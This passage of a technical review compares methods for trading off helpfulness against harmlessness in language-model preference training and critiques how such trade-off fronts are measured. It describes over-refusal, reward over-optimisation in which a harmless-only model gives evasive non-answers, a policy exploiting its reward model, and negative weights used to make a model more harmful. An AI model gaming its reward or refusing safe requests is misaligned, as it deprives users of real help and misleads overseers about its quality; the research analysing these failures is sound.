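PALM did better at three of the four set sizes, but its models were selected from a larger number of trial weights, while the evenly spaced sets included every weight tried. For a fairer comparison, Kim and colleagues applied the same search and pruning to an evenly spaced grid. With three or four models, the largest losses were the same as PALM's, though the evenly spaced search for four models tried 12 weights and PALM's tried 8. On this task, PALM's grid mattered mainly for sets of one or two models.

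Evenly spaced weights can still produce a redundant model. When asked whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun, the model with equal weights gave almost the same answer as the one with all its weight on harmlessness. PALM's intermediate model, with a weight of 0.70 on helpfulness, gave a clearly different answer. The harmlessness model answered that it is not wrong, so a set of models can have varied scores without being good.

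### A plain sweep with the same compute

Most of the comparisons above fix the number of weights or models, which hides how much compute and tuning each method needs. RACO computes a separate gradient for each goal, which requires an extra backward pass, the part of a training step that takes the most compute. Chen and colleagues also tuned the correction radius $c$ for each kind of model and chose values from 0.4 to 0.8. A developer could use the same time to try more weights, train for longer or find a better learning rate for the plain weighted loss.

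Researchers in general multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks, have made this comparison more carefully. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (2022) found that simply adding the losses, with standard regularisation, matched or beat more complex methods. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) found that these methods did no better than well-tuned fixed weights. Neither paper tested preference training of large language models, so the results may not carry over. But RACO's convergence theorem gives a reason to expect something similar, since RACO and the weighted loss share their stopping points.

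A sweep with MODPO is therefore probably the best default for helpfulness and harmlessness. It has been measured to take about 70% less training time than RLHF, and this advantage does not depend on small differences between fronts. Gradient corrections are worth trying when one goal gets worse during training and changing the weight does not help. Developers should not rely on PLC until it has been compared with a tuned weighted sum over repeated runs, especially because it can discount harm.

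PALM's search is most useful when there are many goals, or when testing a model costs more than training it, for example because people have to red-team every candidate. Sweeping the weights in steps of 0.1 takes 11 models with two goals and 286 with four. Kim and colleagues, by contrast, covered a four-goal task to within about 7% by training 11 or 12 models and keeping five.

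## One model with an adjustable trade-off

A set of separately trained models offers only the trade-offs that the developer chose before training. Several methods instead produce one system with a setting that adjusts the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness without more training. The developer can average the parameters of specialised models, train one model to take the weights on helpfulness and harmlessness as an input, or combine several models' predictions while generating text. With any of these methods, a setting of 0.7 may not produce the same behaviour as training with a weight of 0.7.

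### Averaging the parameters of two models

Weight interpolation averages the parameters of models trained for different objectives. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, take one instruction-tuned model and use reinforcement learning to train a separate copy for each reward. If $\theta_H$ and $\theta_S$ are the parameters of the copies trained for helpfulness and harmlessness, the averaged model has parameters

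$$\theta_w = w\,\theta_H + (1-w)\,\theta_S$$

Two training runs therefore yield a model for every value of $w$, each the same size as the originals.

Averaging the weights of two working networks can produce one that doesn't work. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example. An attention layer multiplies queries by keys to calculate how much each earlier word matters. Flipping the sign of both the query matrix and the key matrix leaves the product unchanged, so a network and its flipped copy behave identically. Averaging the two equally sets both matrices to zero, and the layer can no longer distinguish one word from another.

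Rame and colleagues avoid such cases by starting every copy from the same pre-trained model, which keeps the parameters close together during fine-tuning. They then rely on a condition called linear mode connectivity. For every reward $R_k$,

$$R_k(\theta_w) \;\ge\; w\,R_k(\theta_H) + (1-w)\,R_k(\theta_S)$$

A developer could achieve the right-hand side by choosing one of the two models at random for each request, so the condition only requires averaging to do at least as well. Rame and colleagues also hypothesise that the averaged models are Pareto optimal among all models that the same training procedure could produce. They prove that both claims hold approximately when the rewards are simple quadratic functions of the parameters. The evidence for real networks is experimental, and connectivity fails for networks trained from scratch.

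In the helpful-assistant experiment, one copy of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model was trained for each of two rewards. The averaged models scored above the straight line between these two specialists, and their front passed through the point that RLHF reached by weighting the rewards equally. But both reward models scored answers for adequacy and differed mainly in architecture and training, so the experiment is a weak test of goals that conflict.

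Rame and colleagues compared averaging with training a separate model for each weight, on image captioning and summarisation. For summarisation, one reward measured completeness and the other factual accuracy. They computed the area between each method's front and an ideal point, so lower scores are better. Averaging scored about 8% worse on news articles (0.367 against 0.340), about 1% better on Reddit posts (1.176 against 1.186) and the same on image captions (0.140). It needed only two training runs in each test.

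Zhong and colleagues compared rewarded soups with Panacea, their own single adjustable model, on helpfulness and harmlessness. With RLHF on BeaverTails, rewarded soups did much worse, reaching hypervolumes of 517 and 519 on two Llama models, while Panacea reached 915 and 840. With DPO the scores were close, at 0.319 and 0.318 for rewarded soups and 0.322 and 0.337 for Panacea. The DPO figures measure how accurately the models rank pairs of responses, not the rewards of the responses they write, so the two sets of gaps are not directly comparable. Reinforcement learning may also have moved the specialist models that rewarded soups averages further apart, which would make their average less reliable.

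### Training a model to take the weights as input

The most direct way to tell a model which trade-off to make is to write it in the prompt. *Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes a model on responses labelled with their reward scores, so that it learns to associate scores with kinds of response. The developer then changes the trade-off by asking for different scores in the prompt. This needs only supervised fine-tuning of one model, and Yang and colleagues report using about 10% of the GPU hours of multi-objective reinforcement learning. Controllable preference optimisation also puts the desired preference in the prompt.

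Both methods assume that the model will respond sensibly to combinations of scores that were rare or absent in training, but Shi and colleagues point out that this is not guaranteed. In the four-answer example, no answer scores 10 on both goals, though a user could ask for one. Yang and colleagues reduce this risk by using a rule, based on a simplified optimisation problem, to convert the user's preference into the scores to request.

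Other methods feed the trade-off weights into the network. Conditional language policies inject them into the attention layers, according to *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), which adapts such designs to let a model vary how sensitive it is to risk. HyperDPO uses a form of DPO to train a network that takes the weights as an additional input.

### How Panacea works

Panacea builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's parameter matrices and learns a small correction to each. Even these corrections can contain nearly 20 million numbers for Alpaca-7B, and Zhong and colleagues expected it to be difficult to generate them all from a pair of weights. They therefore write each correction as a sum of separate directions, with one number, called a singular value, setting the strength of each:

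$$W = W_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{8} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top + s\,\Big(w\, u_H v_H^\top + (1-w)\, u_S v_S^\top\Big)$$

Here $W_0$ is the frozen matrix. Every trade-off uses the same eight directions in the sum, with strengths $\sigma_i$ learned during training. The last two directions are one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, and the developer's weights set their strengths.

The scale $s$ is needed because the shared strengths usually lie between 0.00001 and 0.01, while the weights can be as large as 1. Panacea learns a separate $s$ for each matrix. When Zhong and colleagues fixed $s$ in advance, every value they tried gave a much worse front.

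Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a random weight $w$ for the current batch of data.
2. Insert $w$ and $1-w$ into every adapted matrix.
3. Compute the RLHF or DPO objective for each goal and combine the two using the same weights.
4. Update the directions, the shared strengths and the scales to improve the combined objective.

After training, the developer or user sets $w$ and the model responds accordingly.

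The formula is linear in $w$, so the model at $w = 0.5$ is exactly the average of the models at 0 and 1. Panacea is therefore also a form of weight interpolation. But Zhong and colleagues train the models in between as well as the two ends, whereas rewarded soups trains only the ends and relies on connectivity for the models in between.

**The claim to recover the whole front.** Zhong and colleagues prove that Panacea finds the best policy for almost every weight, assuming that the model can represent any distribution over responses and that one set of Panacea parameters can reach the best policy for every weight. They argue that the average score over random weights cannot exceed the average of the best possible scores, and can equal it only if the model is optimal at almost every weight.

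The claim therefore depends mostly on the assumption that one set of parameters can serve every weight. With two goals, this means the best policies for all weights must lie on a single straight line in parameter space, and the ends of that line can differ in only two directions per matrix. A large language model could easily violate this assumption.

The experiments are more encouraging than the proof. Panacea, a single model, beat Zhong and colleagues' sweep of 11 weights, and its lead over rewarded soups widened as the number of goals grew. With ten style goals, such as humour and formality, its hypervolume was 0.12, compared with 0.01 for rewarded soups. On Llama 2 with RLHF, however, Panacea's points were less evenly spaced than those of rewarded soups, so equal changes in the trade-off setting changed its behaviour by less equal amounts.

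*PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested a more flexible adapter in which the weights control a small matrix instead of two strengths. The models still lie on a straight line, but its ends can differ in up to four directions per matrix. On PKU-SafeRLHF, this adapter reached a hypervolume of 113.4, compared with 101.8 for a Panacea-style adapter, which suggests that two directions are too few. But *PARM* used the adapter in a model that guides another model, so the gain may not carry over to Panacea's own setting.

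### Mixing predictions during generation

Shi and colleagues' multi-objective decoding (MOD) keeps the specialised models separate and combines their predictions for each token. Let $\pi_H$ and $\pi_S$ be the policies trained for helpfulness and harmlessness. At each step, MOD chooses the next token $y_t$ that maximises

$$\pi_H(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})^{\,w}\;\, \pi_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})^{\,1-w}$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the text so far. This is the same as averaging the logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities.

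The formula comes from the best policies for a KL-penalised reward. If both specialists are optimal and share the same reference policy and $\beta$, then for complete responses

$$\pi_H^{\,w}\,\pi_S^{\,1-w} \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}\; e^{(w\,r_H + (1-w)\,r_S)/\beta}$$

The right-hand side is the best policy for the weighted sum, so multiplying the probabilities gives the policy that training at that weight would produce.

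In the four-answer example with $\beta = 1$, the helpful-only policy gives the full answer 88% of the time, and the harmless-only policy refuses 87% of the time. Choosing between these policies at random would give the partial answer only 7% of the time. Multiplying their probabilities with equal weights raises this to 67%, because the partial answer is the only one that neither policy makes very unlikely.

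**Mixing one token at a time.** The formula is exact for complete responses, but MOD applies it to individual tokens, which can give a very different result. Suppose the full answer and the refusal both start with "The", while the partial and hedged answers start with "Fireworks". The helpful-only policy starts with "The" 88% of the time and the harmless-only policy 87% of the time, so a mixture sampled token by token also starts with "The" about 87% of the time. After that word, it can only comply fully or refuse. The partial answer therefore appears 10% of the time, instead of the 67% that mixing complete responses would give. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that working token by token may reduce performance.

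The loss seems modest in their experiments. On BeaverTails with Alpaca-7B, MOD's front was generally better than that of rewarded soups and slightly worse than that of MODPO, which trains a model for each weight. They also combined three larger models tuned for coding, safety and general quality. With about equal weights, the mixture scored 22.0 on a coding test, while the worst of the three models scored 26.2. With 75% of the weight on the coding model, the mixture scored 45.1, better than the coding model's 41.7. A developer therefore cannot assume that a mixture will perform between its parts.

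PARM leaves the main model frozen and trains a separate guide to steer it. The guide is a language model that takes the weights as input and assigns its own probability to each token:

$$\tilde\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\;\, \pi_{\theta(w)}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})^{1/\beta}$$

The guide can be much smaller than the model it steers. Lin and colleagues steered a 65-billion-parameter Alpaca model with a 7-billion-parameter PARM guide and obtained a hypervolume of 121.7 on PKU-SafeRLHF, compared with 114.8 for GenARM, an earlier method that needs one guide per goal. When they steered the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model instead, PARM reached 113.4, GenARM 99.3, MOD 90.0 and rewarded soups 69.8.

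PARM's training loss is a weighted sum of comparison losses. Like the weighted DPO loss, it averages how often annotators prefer each response, not the scores. A setting of 0.5 therefore targets a different compromise in PARM than in MOD.

LARA, the method in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, needs no trained policy or guide beyond the original model. The developer first sets a limit on the average harm score $c$ and calculates $\lambda$ from the model's own responses. In the best-performing version, the frozen model then writes 20 responses to each prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest $r - \lambda c$. LARA can also steer individual tokens, but its link to the harm limit is then only approximate, and most token-level versions gave unhelpful answers.

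### What each method costs

The table compares the methods for two goals.

| Method | Training or preparation | Computation for each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | Two specialised models | One model |
| Rewards-in-Context | One model | One model |
| Panacea | One model | One model |
| MOD | Two specialised models | Both models at every token |
| PARM | One guide | Main model and guide at every token |
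| LARA, best of 20 | Reward and cost models; 20 responses to each of 2,000 prompts | 20 responses, all scored by both models |

Methods that learn from reward scores also need reward models during training. Lin and colleagues count that conditional language policies require training one more model than the number of goals, which is more than Panacea requires.

Lin and colleagues say that using one guide instead of several makes generation faster in proportion to the number of goals, but their timings show a smaller gain. With three goals, a 7-billion-parameter model and 1.1-billion-parameter guides, generating 512 tokens took 39 seconds with PARM, 48 with GenARM and 59 with a version of MOD that also used small guides. The main model has to run in every case, so removing two small guides cuts only part of the generation time.

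For a service with many users, Panacea or Rewards-in-Context is probably the most practical choice, since each needs one training run and adds little computation per answer. Rewards-in-Context also puts the setting in the prompt, so one copy of the model can serve users with different preferences at the same time. Rewarded soups is attractive when the developer already has specialised models, and MOD is attractive when those models have different architectures but divide text into the same tokens. LARA requires extra computation for every answer, but a developer can change its harm limit without changing the model.

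The methods also differ in which trade-offs they can reach. Panacea and Rewards-in-Context can train the model to produce responses that it rarely gave originally, while LARA can only select from the 20 responses that the frozen model generates.

### Whether more weight on harmlessness means less harm

With a weighted sum, turning the dial towards harmlessness can make a model's answers less harmless on average, even with perfect training. Suppose a first-aid question has a good answer that scores 10 for helpfulness and 2 for harmlessness, and a poor answer that scores 0 on both. The reference policy gives each answer half the time, and $\beta = 1$. With all the weight on helpfulness, the best policy gives the good answer more than 99.99% of the time. With all the weight on harmlessness, it does so only 88% of the time, and average harmlessness falls from 2.00 to 1.76.

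Changing the weight shrinks the gap between the two combined scores from 10 to 2, but the KL penalty stays equally strong, so the policy moves back towards the reference. This can happen on requests where the safe answer is also the helpful one, especially if helpfulness scores vary more.

LARA avoids the problem because it keeps helpfulness at full weight and changes only $\lambda$. The LARA paper proves that the average cost of the exact best policy never rises with $\lambda$. The same is true of choosing the best of 20 responses, and the proof is simpler. If a higher $\lambda$ led the system to choose a higher-cost response, that response would have had an even larger advantage at the lower $\lambda$, so the system would already have chosen it there.

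The measured costs for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model followed this pattern:

| Limit on average cost | Calculated λ | Measured average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |

Changing $\lambda$ has little effect near the end of its range, where a tenfold increase lowers the cost by only 0.14. No value of $\lambda$ met a cost limit of −5.

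These guarantees concern the cost model's scores, and another evaluator's ratings may not change. GPT-4o-mini gave the chosen responses nearly the same harmlessness ratings at $\lambda = 0$, 0.6 and 2, although scores from a public cost model trained on similar labels differed clearly. The researchers' explanation is that GPT-4o-mini does not separate the two goals well. Its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the public reward and cost models. They may be right, but it is also possible that a higher $\lambda$ mostly selects responses that the cost models rate as safer but that are not noticeably safer. Human labels would help to distinguish these explanations.

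Averaged models have no comparable guarantee. Shi and colleagues prove that for some networks and rewards, no average of the specialists is the best policy for an intermediate weight. Even when an average is the best policy, its proportions may differ from the reward weights and may also depend on how each specialist was trained. Rame and colleagues found that for image captions, each reward rose steadily as the model trained for it made up more of the average, as expected. But in an image-generation test with two measures of visual appeal, an average containing 80% or 90% of the model trained for one measure scored higher on that measure than the model alone. If harmlessness behaved like this, the safest model would be an average that included some of the helpfulness specialist, rather than the harmlessness specialist alone.

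Researchers often report the mean inner product, which multiplies each reward by its weight, adds the results, and averages these totals over all weight settings. Lin and colleagues treat a high value as a sign that responses match the user's weights. PARM scored 2.59 and GenARM scored 0.80. But a model that ignored the weights and scored well on both goals would also have a high value. Plotting harm against the weight setting for several kinds of prompt would test more directly whether responses follow the weights.

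### Who should set the trade-off

Zhong and colleagues argue that users should have a choice because their needs differ. Children need a very cautious assistant, they say, while chemists understand the hazards of their work and need detailed help. Rame and colleagues argue that offering a choice is also more transparent. When developers fix the trade-off before training, they make a contested decision for everyone, and the model reflects their own preferences. If users or the public can compare the options first, the choice is better informed and easier to question, and groups whose views differ from the average are less likely to lose out.

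These arguments are strongest when the person who chooses the setting bears the consequences. An adult who wants blunt medical information or crude humour mostly accepts a risk to themselves, but someone who wants instructions for a weapon puts others at risk who have no say in the setting. Users with the worst intentions also have the most reason to lower the harmlessness weight. When Lin and colleagues set it to zero, their system answered a request for help with insurance fraud by listing ways to commit it.

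Some methods also accept negative weights. Shi and colleagues gave one to the harmlessness model, so that MOD favoured responses to which that model assigned low probability. As the weights on helpfulness and harmlessness went from 1 and 0 to 5 and −4, the harmlessness score fell from −8.3 to −14.9. Anyone with access to a harmlessness model's probabilities can therefore use it to make another model more harmful. Rewarded soups produced only a repeated word at the same setting, which prevented misuse but made the model useless.

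The chemist example also works only if the user really is a chemist, which a dial does not check. Access to dangerous technical details should depend on some verification of the user, such as an account managed by a laboratory, rather than on a preference that anyone can select.

Rame and colleagues endorse "personalization within bounds", partly because they worry that tailored models could reinforce users' biases and polarise public debate. They suggest that models trained on carefully inspected rewards could set the bounds. For harm, this would mean that the developer sets a minimum level of safety and users choose only among trade-offs that meet it. In the four-answer example, requiring every answer to score at least 7 for harmlessness would leave only the hedged answer and the refusal. On most everyday requests, such a minimum would rule out little that users want.

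Restricting the dial's range alone does not enforce the minimum level of harmlessness, because harm may not change steadily between the ends. Interpolating the weights of the two end models partly solves this. If linear connectivity holds for harmlessness, every interpolated model scores at least as well as the corresponding weighted average of the two end models' scores. A developer could therefore train both end models under the same limit on average harm, and the models in between should meet it too. The developer would still need to test some of them, because linear connectivity has been observed but is not guaranteed, and a model can meet a limit on average harm while still causing rare, severe harm.

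Mixing probabilities has no such property. Suppose two models each answer a dangerous question fully 30% of the time and refuse 70%, but never use each other's wording for the refusal. Each refusal then has zero probability under one of the models, so the product of its probabilities is zero, and the formula for complete responses always gives the full answer. Two models can therefore each meet a limit on harm while their mixture breaks it, although real models share more of their wording than the two in this example.

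A single harmlessness weight also controls too many kinds of harm. The 14 harm categories in BeaverTails range from offensive language to terrorism, and a user who lowers the weight to get cruder jokes may also get more dangerous instructions. Developers could train separate scores for these kinds of harm, let users adjust the weights for harms that mainly affect themselves, and keep the rest fixed.

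## How a front is measured

Most comparisons between these methods use a measured front, and often a single number calculated from it. That number depends on the prompts, response length, evaluator and formula, so different choices can change which method ranks higher.

### What the plot shows

Each point on a published front is usually one model, or one setting of an adjustable model, plotted by its average scores over a set of test prompts. Researchers leave out the dominated points and join the rest with a line. The line always slopes downwards, because a point that was better than its neighbour on both goals would dominate it, so the slope is not evidence that the goals conflict. Guo and colleagues found a correlation of −0.67 between helpfulness and harmlessness among the adapters kept by EvoPref, their evolutionary search, and took it as confirmation of a conflict. But the search tends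 to keep adapters that few others dominate, which would produce some negative correlation by itself.

Fronts from different papers are rarely comparable because researchers score different things. The table compares the 2026 set-ups for EvoPref, PLC (Tan and colleagues) and RACO (Chen and colleagues).

| Method | Harmlessness score | Longest response | Sampling temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLC | Reward model based on GPT-2 | 128 tokens | 1.0 |
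| RACO | Public Safe RLHF cost model, sign reversed | 2,048 tokens | 0.6 |
| EvoPref | Share of responses that a safety classifier passes | 512 tokens | 0.7 |

A limit of 128 tokens allows roughly 100 English words, which is enough for a refusal but often too short for a full set of instructions. A short limit can therefore make detailed answers less helpful and cut off the harmful steps in dangerous ones.

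Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. In the four-answer example, the policy trained at equal weights with $\beta = 1$ averages 6.7 for helpfulness and 6.1 for harmlessness. If a temperature of 0.6 acted on whole answers, this policy would give the partial answer 87% of the time instead of 67%. Its average helpfulness would rise to 7.5 without further training, and its average harmlessness would stay at 6.1.

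Some fronts do not score the model's own responses at all. In an experiment on summaries, Chen and colleagues took held-out pairs and measured how strongly the model preferred the better summary $y^+$ to the worse one $y^-$:

$$m = \mathbb{E}\big[\sigma\big(\log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)\big)\big]$$

The margin $m$ was calculated once with labels for quality and once with labels for conciseness. Since $\sigma(z) + \sigma(-z) = 1$, the two margins add up to 1 on the 60% of pairs with conflicting labels, whatever the model does, so only the other pairs can move the front outwards. The front also gives little idea of how good the model's own summaries would be.

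### Hypervolume

Hypervolume is the area that a set of points dominates, measured from a reference point $z = (z_H, z_S)$ that the researcher chooses. For a set $P$ of points with helpfulness $p_H$ and harmlessness $p_S$,

$$\mathrm{HV}(P) = \text{area of } \bigcup_{p \in P}\, [z_H,\, p_H] \times [z_S,\, p_S]$$

Each point contributes a rectangle, and overlapping parts count once.

In the four-answer example, the full answer A is at (10, 0), the partial answer B at (8, 6) and the refusal C at (0, 10). Measured from the reference point (0, 0), the three together cover an area of 48, the same as B alone. Measured from (−1, −1), B covers 9 × 7 = 63, A adds 2 and C adds 4, for a total of 69.

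The reference point can even decide which set wins. Compare B alone with the pair A and C:

| Reference point | B alone | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 48 | 0 |
| (−1, −1) | 63 | 21 |
| (−8, −8) | 224 | 224 |
| (−10, −10) | 288 | 300 |

Tan and colleagues place their reference point at the worst scores seen in any of their experiments. Adding one very poor baseline therefore moves the reference point outwards and gives more credit to extreme models, which can change the ranking of the other methods even if their scores stay the same.

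Readers cannot interpret a hypervolume without knowing its reference point. Guo and colleagues report a hypervolume of 0.84 for EvoPref on three scores that run from 0 to 1, but they give no reference point. If it were the origin, the hypervolume could not exceed the highest score on any single goal, so at least one adapter would need an honesty score of 0.84 or more. Yet their honesty score is accuracy on TruthfulQA, and the highest accuracy they report on that test is 54.9%. They probably rescaled the scores or put the reference point below zero.

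Testing more settings also raises hypervolume. Mixtures of B and C lie on a straight line between the two. Measured from (0, 0), B and C alone have a hypervolume of 48. Adding the equal mixture raises it to 56, using three evenly spaced mixtures raises it to 60, and including the whole line raises it to 64. Comparing an adjustable model tested at 50 settings with six separately trained models therefore partly measures the number of tests, so both sides should have the same number of points.

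Adding the hedged answer D, at (3, 8), to A, B and C raises the hypervolume from 48 to 54, although no weighted sum selects D. Adding the mixture of B and C that is as helpful as D would instead raise it to 55.5. A new model can therefore raise the hypervolume just by filling a gap between the tested points, even when mixing two existing models would have filled it better.

### Distance and spread

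Inverted generational distance (IGD) starts from a reference front $F$. For each point on $F$, it takes the distance to the nearest point in the set $P$, then averages these distances:

$$\mathrm{IGD}(P, F) = \frac{1}{|F|} \sum_{f \in F} \min_{p \in P} \lVert f - p \rVert$$

A lower IGD is better. Suppose the reference front consists of A, B and C. B alone is 6.3 from A and 8.9 from C, so its IGD is 5.1. The pair A and C misses only B, so its IGD is 2.1. The pair is therefore far better than B alone by IGD, even though its hypervolume measured from (0, 0) is zero.

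Nobody knows the attainable front for a language model, so Tan and colleagues built their reference front from the undominated points of all the methods they compared. A method that supplies most of those points will almost automatically score well on inverted generational distance (IGD), because its distance from the points it supplied is zero. IGD also depends on units, because the goal measured in larger numbers contributes most of the distance.

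Maximum spread measures how far apart the extremes are. With $K$ goals, it is

$$\mathrm{MS}(P) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \Big(\max_{p \in P} p_k - \min_{p \in P} p_k\Big)^2}$$

Answers A and C alone have a spread of 10, the same as all four answers together. One model that always complies and one that always refuses therefore score as well on spread as a full range of compromises. On BeaverTails, Tan and colleagues report a spread of 1.4 for PLC and 0.6 for Rewards-in-Context, so PLC's models covered a wider range. Spread does not measure how good the models between the extremes were.

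Tan and colleagues also measure preference compliance, the cosine of the angle between the weight vector and the score vector. With equal weights, B has a compliance of 0.99, while a useless answer that scores (1, 1) has the maximum of 1, so compliance is informative only alongside a measure of quality.

### Choosing the evaluator

The reward models used to train the policy are the easiest evaluators to apply. They show whether the optimisation worked, but they can't reveal over-optimisation, in which the training score keeps rising while an independent score stalls or falls.

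Bai and colleagues detected that a policy was exploiting its reward model by scoring the policy with a second reward model, trained on the other half of their data. They repeated the test with policies and reward models of seven sizes and found that larger reward models were harder to exploit.

A second reward model is an easy but incomplete check because, as Bai and colleagues warned, the two models might share the same failures. In one comparison that researchers wrote by hand, the honest response said it didn't know how US presidential elections work, while the other claimed to have searched Google and gave the total number of electors as 270 instead of 538. Anthropic's reward models scored the second response much higher. Another model trained on similar comparisons would probably make the same mistake.

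When a model is trained on two rewards, its training scores can measure one goal well and the other poorly. Tan and colleagues scored six versions of Llama-3.1-8B, trained on HH-RLHF, with both the training reward models and DeepSeek-V3.2. Their labels for the two single-goal models seem to be swapped, so the table identifies each model by the reward it scores well on.

| Model | Helpfulness reward | Harmlessness reward | Judged helpfulness | Judged harmlessness |
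|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | 1.91 | −1.23 | 5.79 | 8.47 |
| Harmless-only | −0.35 | 1.12 | 3.57 | 8.71 |
| Rewarded soups | −0.68 | −0.09 | 4.03 | 8.33 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 1.42 | −0.10 | 4.41 | 8.56 |
| GAPO | 1.72 | −0.33 | 5.18 | 8.87 |
| PLC | 1.93 | 0.18 | 5.71 | 9.28 |

The rank correlation between the training reward and the judge's score is 0.89 for helpfulness but only 0.31 for harmlessness. Under the training rewards, the front consists of PLC and the harmless-only model, but under the judge's scores, PLC dominates the harmless-only model and the helpful-only model narrowly joins the front.

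The harmless-only model's sample answers help explain the difference. When a user asked whether to skip paying a ticket, it replied "What do you mean?" When another asked how to quieten children on a flight, it repeated the question. These replies contain nothing harmful, and many of the responses that workers preferred in HH-RLHF were harmless for the same reason. This looks like over-optimisation of the harmlessness reward, but the table covers only finished models, so it can't show when the two scores began to diverge. The right point to stop training on both rewards may also differ from the right point for either alone, as Moskovitz and colleagues found with two correlated rewards.

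**Language models as judges.** A separate language model used as a judge has no direct part in training, but its instructions determine what it measures. Tan and colleagues told their harmlessness judge to balance safety with helpfulness. A safe response that refuses a harmless request gets 6 to 8 out of 10, and the top marks go to responses that handle risk without lecturing. Their helpfulness judge takes off marks for dangerous advice. Each score therefore partly measures the other goal, and replacing an evasive reply with a good one raises both. This may be a sensible way to rate an assistant, but it makes any trade-off between the goals look smaller.

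A high average can also hide individual failures. PLC averaged 9.28 for harmlessness, but its sample answer to the ticket question began with "Yes" and called ticket costs a form of unfair taxation. It then recommended that the user pay all fees required by law.

Chen and colleagues plotted helpfulness and harmlessness on separate axes, scored by the public reward and cost models. Those models were trained on labels much like the ones in the training data, so the plots largely measure how well each method learned those labels. As an outside check, GPT-5.1 picked the better of two responses, with instructions to put harmlessness first. The result combines both goals in one number, so it can't confirm a model's position on either axis. The instruction is also wrong for models meant to favor helpfulness. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, RACO can win by being more cautious than that weight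 calls for.

Human judges are the most direct check on a learned score. For a rigorous test, Bai and colleagues describe saving the policy at several stages of training and having crowdworkers compare the versions. Human comparisons are slow and expensive, and judges disagree. On about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's largest reward model agreed with the company's researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. The choice of judge can also change the size of a result, as it did for Beaver-v3's gain in helpfulness.

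Having people evaluate every point on the front is usually too expensive. A reasonable compromise is to use a learned score for the whole front and have people compare a few models, including both extremes and the one the developer would release.

### Testing for over-refusal

A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on many harmlessness tests. The usual helpfulness score may not show that a model is refusing safe requests. Suppose a tenth of the helpfulness prompts sound dangerous but are safe. A model that starts refusing them all loses at most about a tenth of its average score, and slightly better answers to the other prompts can offset much of the loss.

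In EvoPref, Guo and colleagues used Llama Guard, a safety classifier, to score harmlessness both during the search and in the final test on 500 adversarial prompts. Their safest adapter passed 93.8% of the time, compared with 91.2% for EvoPref's main result. Some of this gain could come from refusing more often, or from errors in the classifier. The safest adapter scored only slightly lower on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, at 7.53 instead of 7.62. This suggests it still handles ordinary requests well, but few ordinary requests resemble dangerous ones, so the test may miss refusals of harmless requests that do.

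XSTest contains 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast, so a model that always refuses scores 100% on the unsafe prompts and 0% on the safe ones. But because the test is small, a score of 90% on the safe prompts has a 95% margin of error of almost 4 percentage points, which could hide the difference between two neighbouring models on a front.

OR-Bench, released in 2024, is much larger. It has about 80,000 safe prompts that language models produced by rewriting toxic ones, a harder subset of about 1,000, and 600 toxic prompts to catch models that answer everything. With 1,000 prompts, the same margin of error falls to about 2 points. But language models also checked which prompts were safe, so some labels may be wrong.

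Even with a good test, people have to decide which refusals are mistakes. Chen and colleagues trained models using several methods, with a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, and asked them for slang terms for adult films. The model trained with RACO declined to give any and offered concepts from film analysis instead, while the others gave lists of slang. Chen and colleagues present the RACO model's answer as safer and still informative. Someone who considers the question harmless would call it over-refusal, but a judge told to put harmlessness first would probably favour it.

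Tan and colleagues penalised over-refusal within the harmlessness score, so a fall in that score could mean either more harm or more unnecessary refusals. Researchers should therefore report over-refusal as a separate score.

### What a front should report

Tan and colleagues note that the field has no standard way to test whether responses match a chosen set of weights. Until it has one, readers need six pieces of information to check a front:

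- The evaluator for each axis, with its full instructions, and whether the same model or labels also played a part in training.
- The reference point and any rescaling, along with the coordinates of every point, so that others can recalculate the hypervolume.
- The source and number of test prompts, and how many are ordinary, harmful, or safe but alarming.
- The sampling temperature, the length limit and the number of responses per prompt.
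- The number of training runs behind each point, and how much the results varied by chance. Guo and colleagues set a good example by reporting medians and ranges over 30 runs.
- The computing time given to each baseline, including tuning. Guo and colleagues gave every method the same budget, but they chose EvoPref's settings in preliminary tests and used a single learning rate for all the gradient-based baselines.

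## Whether fronts repeat from one training run to the next

Someone who repeats the work behind a published front may get a different one. How it differs depends on what changed between the two attempts.

A new seed changes the order of the training examples, the responses the policy samples and the starting values of any added parameters. Each point in a sweep comes from its own training run, so these differences scatter the points. A point can move along the front, to a different trade-off that is just as good, or across it, to a better or worse model. Scatter across the front can reverse the ranking of two methods that are close together.

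New preference data has a broader effect because it can move the whole curve at once. Reward models trained on different comparisons make different errors, and those errors can affect every policy trained against them.

Further training of a finished model, for instance to adapt it to a company's customer service, may move it to a different trade-off from the one its developer chose, or leave it below the front.

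Repeating runs doesn't help if researchers then plot only the best ones. If scores are normally distributed, the best of three runs is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 30 is about two. So a front that pools the undominated points from many runs will look better than one drawn from a single run, even if the methods are equally good.

### What researchers have repeated

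The table shows how some of the methods' authors handled repeated training.

| Method | Training runs per setting | What the repeats or error bars cover |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF (Dai and colleagues) | No repeats described in the main text | No error bars |
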